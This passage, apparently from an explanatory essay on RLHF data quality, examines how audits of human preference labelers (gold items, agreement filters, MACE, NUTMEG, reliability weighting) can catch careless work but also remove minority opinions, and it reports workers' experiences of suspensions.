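Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every item has one correct answer and that anyone who gives a different answer has made an error. Huang and colleagues keep this assumption, although they describe the "true preference" as a statistical summary rather than an objective fact. *How Humans Help LLMs* instead treats each careful label as a random draw from a population, so the minority who prefer the long answer about necklaces haven't made a mistake.

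The assumption can make the method discard good votes. Suppose 70% of labelers always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer detail. Half of the comparisons depend on length, and the other half depend on a fact that everyone gets right. With enough votes on each comparison, the method will treat the majority's preference as correct and conclude that the 30% are right only half the time. That is no better than guessing, so it will give their votes no weight, even on the facts. Likewise, if most labelers used the same shortcut, the method would treat the shortcut's answers as correct, and careful labelers would look unreliable.

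Allowing ties helps only partly. Huang's method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and left them out of training. This avoids teaching the chatbot a doubtful winner but discards the information that people are divided. Keeping every vote doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Zhang and colleagues found that reward models remained overconfident even when trained on all the individual labels.

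Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting labelers by their consistency with themselves. The weight would be either the average or the lowest of several scores, including consistency over time and under different wordings. Someone who scores 0.9 on three measures and 0.3 on the fourth would get a weight of 0.75 by the average and 0.3 by the minimum. Neither version catches labelers who take shortcuts consistently.

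Another option is to give the training algorithm the probability that each label is backwards. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns each comparison a weight w, the probability that the recorded choice matches the true preference. A label with w = 1 counts in full, one with w = 0.5 has no influence, and one with w = 0 counts as the opposite choice.

A labeler who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons has a w of 0.9, because half of the flips come out right. In the necklace example, the algorithm would predict that 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27%, or 68%, of the recorded choices favor the short answer. Such a labeler would produce that share, so the algorithm can recover the full reward gap of 1 instead of the shrunken 0.78. Weights below 0.5 could make even the labels of someone who deliberately picked the worse response usable, but if the flag is mistaken, they count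 an honest minority opinion as evidence for the opposite preference.

### How far back to discard

A flag indicates a current problem, but the labeler's work may have started to decline weeks earlier. Hidden gold items can't be added to finished work, so the best evidence of its quality is how the labeler answered the gold items at the time.

Suppose a second test has confirmed that Ines's gold accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80%, and the developer wants to know when the drop began. It can add up the CUSUM steps from each possible starting week to the present, counting +1.39 for each miss and −0.17 for each correct answer. A higher total means that starting week fits the record better. If all six weeks were equally likely beforehand, the developer can find each week's probability by raising e to the power of each total and dividing each result by their sum.

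| Week | Misses in 20 gold items | Decline began this week | Decline had begun by this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 34% | 39% |
| 5 | 3 | 47% | 86% |
| 6 | 4 | 14% | 100% |

The problem most likely began in week five, but there is a 39% chance that the work from week four is affected too. Discarding only the flagged week would probably leave 400 poor labels in the data, while discarding all the labeler's work would lose at least two weeks of almost certainly sound labels.

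The cutoff for discarding labels depends on how much harm a bad label does. If a bad label does as much harm as a sound one does good, the developer should discard the labels from any week that is more likely than not to be affected, which means weeks five and six. If it does twice as much harm, because Ines was following a chatbot or a shortcut, the threshold falls to a one-in-three chance, and the developer should discard week four's labels as well. If her lapses were random, her later labels still contain useful information, and giving them less weight is better than deleting them.

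A reviewer can also resolve the doubt about week four by re-judging some of the 400 comparisons. If the reviewer picks clear ones, on which careful people would agree with the reviewer 95% of the time, about 46 are enough to tell 95% agreement from 80%, with a 5% risk of error each way.

Relabeling all three doubtful weeks would take 1,200 new judgments. *RLTHF* (2025) suggests that relabeling a well-chosen fraction may be enough. It started with preference labels from GPT-4o and had people re-judge selected comparisons. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels for 6% of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. However, a language model's errors probably follow patterns, which makes them easier to find than a tired person's random slips.

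Relabeling is fully effective only if it happens before training, a point at which Ziegler's team had often not yet noticed a decline.

### What workers say about scores and suspensions

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Employers or platforms had suspended 31% of the respondents, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. Only 14% said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. The two groups recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints, and many respondents did other kinds of data work. The figures are therefore weak evidence about preference labelers as a whole, but they show that suspending a flagged labeler can leave that person without pay.

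A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described losing access for three months for violating "community guidelines". Support sent what looked like a template reply. A manager eventually restored the account, and the worker concluded that an automated flag was the only reason for the suspension. Another former Outlier worker called the projects "subjective but they like to say it is objective". When this worker disputed a reviewer's mark, managers often suggested doing more good work to raise the average instead of looking at the appeal. That advice leaves a mistaken mark in place, and a developer who relies on the scores doesn't find out that the reviewer was wrong.

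Some demands on labelers look impossible to meet reliably. A worker at the contractor GlobalLogic said that raters had almost no training and were expected to be 97% accurate. If accuracy were measured on 20 gold items a week, a single miss would put a labeler below that target, and someone who gets 95% of items right would fail in 64% of weeks. Workers also blamed poor work on time limits and constantly changing instructions, and retraining one person won't fix either. In addition, 53% of respondents said they weren't paid for the tests that qualify them for jobs.

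Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the platform withholds its reasons to avoid helping scammers, but "we deserve to be told why we are losing our livelihood". A developer can partly address both concerns by telling the labeler what kind of problem it found, such as missed factual errors in long responses, without revealing which comparisons were tests.

Removing a labeler without explanation also makes it hard to tell whether the decision was about the quality of their work. SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions.

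The companies have said little publicly about mistaken flags. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* describes an event at which contributors told journalists how the work had helped them, and quotes Outlier's general manager calling contributors "the heart of Outlier". Scale did respond to a different case, in which workers on its Remotasks platform lost their access and their income without failing any audit, and found out when they tried to log in. According to the journalist Jon Gold, who relays reporting by Rest of World, a spokesperson blamed the lack of notice on an administrative error and gave security as a reason for the shutdowns.

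## Do audits narrow the range of preferences recorded?

Removing labelers after an audit changes whose choices train the reward model. The recorded preferences hardly change if the removed labelers would have chosen much like those who stay. But if their choices would have differed, the audit can remove a minority's preferences from the data, even when everyone in that minority works carefully.

Suppose 70% of labelers share one set of tastes and 30% share another. The majority match the reference labels on 85% of gold items and the minority on 75%. This gap could arise if one gold item in five depended on taste, with the majority matching the reference label on 75% of those items and the minority on 25%, and both groups matching it on 87.5% of the rest.

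The developer gives everyone 50 gold items and keeps those who get at least 40 right. About 88% of the majority pass, but only 26% of the minority. Now take an ordinary comparison on which 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority prefer response A:

| | Minority's share of labelers | Recorded support for A | Reward gap that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 30% | 65% | 0.62 |
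| After one round | 11% | 74% | 1.06 |
| After a second, independent round | 4% | 78% | 1.28 |

A 10-point difference in scores becomes a threefold difference in pass rates because the pass mark lies between the two groups' averages. Using more gold items makes this worse, because a longer test measures scores more precisely and the scores here partly reflect taste. With 200 items and a pass mark of 160, about 98% of the majority would pass but only 6% of the minority, and the minority's share would fall to about 3% in a single round.

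If the developer replaced everyone who failed the first round with recruits from the original population, the minority's share would recover from 11% to 17%. The gain would be temporary, because the recruits would then face the same audit.

If both groups match the gold items equally often, they pass at the same rate, so the minority's share stays at 30% and support for A stays at 65%, however strict the audit is.

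### Careless labels distort the data too

Leaving careless labelers in the pool also distorts the recorded preferences. If 20% of labelers choose at random, recorded support for A falls from 65% to 62%, and removing those labelers restores the true figure.

A real audit may remove both labelers who answer at random and labelers who hold the minority view. Suppose a fifth of the labelers flip coins and the rest divide 70 to 30 as before. A coin-flipper has about one chance in 84,000 of getting at least 40 of the 50 gold items right, so the audit removes practically all of them. But it also removes most of the minority, and recorded support for A rises from 62% to 74%, which increases the error from 3 points to 9.

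A lower pass mark narrows the recorded preferences much less. If labelers need only 35 correct answers, 0.3% of coin-flippers pass, along with 84% of the minority and over 99% of the majority. Recorded support for A is then 67%. But the effect accumulates over a long campaign. After five independent rounds, the minority's share would fall to 15% and recorded support for A would rise to 72%.

### When disagreement is information

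Whether these removals are a mistake depends on what the disagreement means. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015, and Plank in 2022, against treating every departure from a single correct label as an error. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make the idea more practical. They reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects, and identified five sources of problems with labels. The examples in this table are invented:

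| Source | Example in preference work | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ines overlooks a wrong date | Retrain, give feedback or remove labelers |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say whether accuracy outranks tone | Improve the instructions or the answer options |
| Impossibility | The prompt refers to an attachment that nobody can open | Repair or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | Labelers differ over the necklace answers | Improve the instructions or the answer options |
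| Identity | A chatbot makes the choices for a labeler | Remove labelers |

Harvey and colleagues suggest removing labelers only for error and identity. A developer can't tell from an agreement rate which of the five sources caused the disagreement, so removing everyone with a low rate treats all disagreement as error. Harvey's team cites an example from a 2025 study led by another Zhang, in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work of many labelers and refusing to pay them. If the instructions were unclear, the next group of labelers would disagree just as much.

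The suggested remedy for subjectivity suits labelers who stand in for the designers, but not those whom the developer pays for their own opinions.

Even researchers who value disagreement may lose it when they choose final labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues regard the Setswana students' disagreements over negative and neutral tweets as meaningful. But when only two of the three students agreed, the team used their label, and it left out tweets on which all three disagreed.

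### What agreement filters remove in practice

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It tests three common ways of finding careless labelers from their answers alone. The simplest computes Cohen's κ between a labeler and every other labeler, then averages the results. CrowdTruth also scores agreement, but counts disagreement less on items that divide people. MACE, which is related to Dawid and Skene's method, estimates how often each labeler gives the correct answer and how often they ignore the item and follow a habit.

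Fleisig and colleagues used two datasets in which careless labelers had already been identified by other means. The first comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 people in the US judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations and 19 of them were marked as unreliable. The second was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences, with 40 marked as unreliable. The team ranked the labelers by each method, removed increasing numbers of the lowest-ranked, and compared the remaining answers with those of the reliable labelers.

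On the survey, no method at any cutoff classified people more accurately than removing nobody, so at least half of the people each filter removed were reliable. On DICES, MACE and the κ filter beat removing nobody while they removed less than a tenth of the labelers, and did best at 2–4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. As removals increased, all the methods eventually moved the average answers further from those of the reliable labelers.

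Fleisig's team therefore recommends removing fewer than 5% of labelers based on their answers. On DICES, that limit would keep at least 13 of the 19 unreliable labelers, so it protects minority opinions but doesn't solve the problem of careless work.

Simulations helped explain why the filters did poorly. All three were good at catching simulated labelers who answered at random, but only MACE caught those who always gave the most common answer, and only on DICES. When opinions vary widely, these labelers agree with others fairly often, while a careful person with unusual views doesn't. Most of the real unreliable labelers looked like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer.

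That last finding is partly circular, because one reason Aroyo's team marked people as unreliable was that they gave every conversation the same label. In preference work, the closest match to the simulation's fixed answers is always picking the longer response. If most people prefer longer responses, a labeler who does this may score higher than a careful one who prefers short responses.

### Who gets removed

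Developers rarely publish removals by group, and failing an attention check doesn't always mean that someone was careless. Fleisig and colleagues cite work by Gadiraju and others showing that genuine workers sometimes fail for innocent reasons. DICES is an exception, because Aroyo's team published the makeup of the pool both before and after it removed the 19 people:

| Group | Before | Removed | Share removed |
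|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

The team removed men at nearly three times the rate of women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, but with so many groups to compare, one such gap is not very surprising. The men may also have been less careful, since the team looked for suspiciously fast work and identical answers, not unusual opinions.

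The effect on the recorded opinions was probably small. Men's share of the pool fell from 50% to 45%, so even if men and women differed by 20 points on some question, the overall result would move by about one point. An audit that scored labelers against experts could have had a much larger effect. The experts' labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, mostly because the experts called a conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. A labeler who matched the crowd's majority every time would have scored 66% against the experts.

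According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, labelers over 55 who worked on the Community Alignment dataset had so much trouble with the labeling tool that they needed help by video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. An audit that counts unfinished work as a failure would remove some of them for reasons unrelated to their judgment. The researchers also suspect that requiring English made it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries.

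The published tables show an uneven final sample. People over 55 made up 12% of the labelers in the US but only 4% in India, where 69% of labelers were men. But the tables cover only the labelers who remained, so they can't show how the quality checks changed the sample. About 270 of the 3,603 labelers, or 8%, were over 55. If the 3,603 exclude the roughly 350 people Meta removed, the over-55 share before the removals was somewhere between 7% (if none of the 350 were over 55) and 16% (if all of them were). The removals could therefore have halved older people's share or slightly increased it.

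Meta tried to correct the imbalance by recruiting a second wave of labelers from underrepresented groups and selecting subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. People over 55 make up 17% of the French subset, compared with 8% of all the French labelers, but balancing meant leaving out more than half of the French labelers. Balancing also can't recover the opinions of people who left. If the older people who stayed were the ones most comfortable with technology, giving them more weight would not represent the older people who left.

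Some narrowing happens before any audit. To record a wide range of views, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whose preferences the data contain. But the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English. Even a perfectly fair audit of such a pool would preserve these imbalances.

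### Learning to give the expected answer

An audit can also narrow the data without removing anyone. In the invented campaign, a minority labeler has a 26% chance of passing by answering honestly and an 88% chance by answering as a majority labeler would. So people who need the work have a strong reason to learn what the auditors expect, and feedback on gold items makes this easier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people readily pick up such rules.

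Suppose everyone keeps their job, but minority labelers start to answer half of their comparisons as the majority would. Their recorded support for response A rises from 30% to 55%, and the overall figure rises from 65% to 72.5%. This distorts the overall figure nearly as much as one round of removals. A report on the makeup of the pool would still show a minority of 30%, and agreement between labelers would have improved.

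Telling labelers to give their own opinion, as Meta did, may help, but only if the scoring doesn't contradict the instruction. A developer could also check whether labelers have learned to imitate the auditors by repeating comparisons they judged before they first received feedback. If they have, their reversals will mostly be towards the answers the auditors favor.

### Separating carelessness from minority opinion

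Some newer methods try to identify careless labelers without assuming that the majority is right. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each item a separate correct answer for each group of labelers. The model assumes that an attentive labeler gives their own group's answer, while an inattentive one follows a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. It uses the labels to estimate each group's answer to each item and how often each labeler pays attention.

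Suppose Ines belongs to a group that prefers detailed answers. When she chooses the longer text about necklaces, MACE lowers her score if most labelers chose the shorter one. NUTMEG does not, because it compares her with her own group. If she chooses at random, she will often disagree with her group as well, and her score will fall under both methods.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 labelers, a fifth of them in the minority, and five labels for each of 500 items. The correlation between estimated and true attentiveness was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. The test was favorable to NUTMEG because everyone in a simulated group had the same opinion, as the model assumes, whereas real groups are more divided.

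The simulations also support removing or discounting careless labels. NUTMEG's accuracy in recovering the minority's opinions fell by about 4 percentage points when the share of careless answers rose from 0% to 25%. A minority supplies few labels for each item, so it has few careful answers to outweigh a careless one.

For the same reason, NUTMEG needs many labels per item. In a simulation where a tenth of answers were careless, five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's answers with 92% accuracy when the minority was 30% of the pool. A 10% minority would have needed more than 15 labels per item. With only five, 59% of items would have no label from that minority. Many preference campaigns collect only one label for most comparisons, so a developer could use NUTMEG only on a shared sample that many people judge.

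In tests on real data, Ivey's team trained models to predict how different demographic groups would rate texts. NUTMEG improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The team suspects that opinions about offensiveness didn't follow the demographic groups they used. The method would have the same weakness in a campaign where labelers differed mainly in whether they liked short or long answers, unless the developer grouped them by their past choices. But then labelers who share a shortcut could form a group and appear competent.

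*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a test to run before choosing a method. It checks whether the labels look as if people shared one correct answer or as if individuals had different, equally valid answers. Combining labels into one answer makes sense in the first case, but modeling individual opinions or their spread may be better in the second. The paper demonstrates the framework on VariErr, a dataset about how pairs of sentences relate, in which four labelers later reviewed the labels. A label counts as an error if the person who gave it no longer stands by it. This definition allows for unusual views but requires an extra round of review.

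### Reducing the damage

The simplest remedy is to use gold items that no group disputes. If both groups in the invented campaign chose the fixed answer 95% of the time, almost every careful labeler would get at least 40 of 50 right, and labelers who guess at random would still almost always fail.

To find such items, a developer can show each candidate to 20 people from each group and keep it only if at least 19 in every group choose the fixed answer. An item that splits a group 75 to 25 would pass in that group only 2% of the time. About a quarter of the good items would also fail in each group, so the developer needs many candidates.

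Factual errors are a good source of undisputed items. Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of various chatbot qualities on a 100-point scale, and factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. People agreed much less about the importance of values and creativity. But people who agree that accuracy matters may not be equally good at finding mistakes. For example, an item about an American tax form could be harder for people in other countries. Two of the researchers Harvey's team interviewed stressed that gold items must be representative or they will consistently miss problems. Undisputed items can't fully meet that standard, because they leave out close calls.

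The repeat items that *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes don't penalize unusual tastes, but they are rare in practice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and others, in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported whether labelers gave the same answer when shown an item again. One researcher they interviewed said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

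Even repeat items can put a minority at a disadvantage if none of the responses suits its members. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared 21 language models with a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. When the models produced four responses to an everyday English prompt, in 60–80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, such as respect for religion and authority, or none emphasized economic and physical security. A labeler who wants such a response but isn't shown one may choose almost arbitrarily and give a different answer next time. The audit would then record inconsistency, even though the labeler had a clear preference that none of the responses matched. The paper's solution is to ask a model for several responses that reflect different values, which makes everyone's choices more informative.

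Reporting removal rates by group takes little work if the developer already knows the labelers' backgrounds. In a pool of 1,000, the hypothetical audit would remove about 221 of 300 minority labelers and 84 of 700 majority labelers, an obvious difference. With groups as small as those in DICES, only very large differences would stand out. A gap is a good reason to have someone review the removed labelers' work without seeing their scores or group, though it doesn't prove that the audit is unfair.

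Such reports can reveal narrowing only if the groups match the divisions in people's preferences. In the five-country survey, values varied widely within each country but little between countries. Removal rates by country could therefore be identical even if the audit had removed most people with traditional values. Collecting more personal information would allow finer comparisons, but labelers may not want to share their religion or politics with an employer that can dismiss them.

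If a developer keeps the removed labels and records why it removed each one, it can check for narrowing without knowing anyone's background, by comparing the results with and without those labels. It can also restore them if the audit turns out to be wrong. Researchers often can't make this comparison. Fleisig et al. considered 22 datasets and could use only two. Some, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, didn't identify careless labelers, and for several others the removed answers no longer existed.

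The developer could mistake the removed labels for guesses. In the invented campaign without coin-flippers, the people who failed the first round would support response A 44% of the time, because they are a mixture of minority labelers who mostly reject A and unlucky majority labelers who mostly prefer it. That rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better check is how the removed people did on gold items that no group disputes. Coin-flippers would get about half of these items right, while careful people with unusual tastes would do as well as everyone else.
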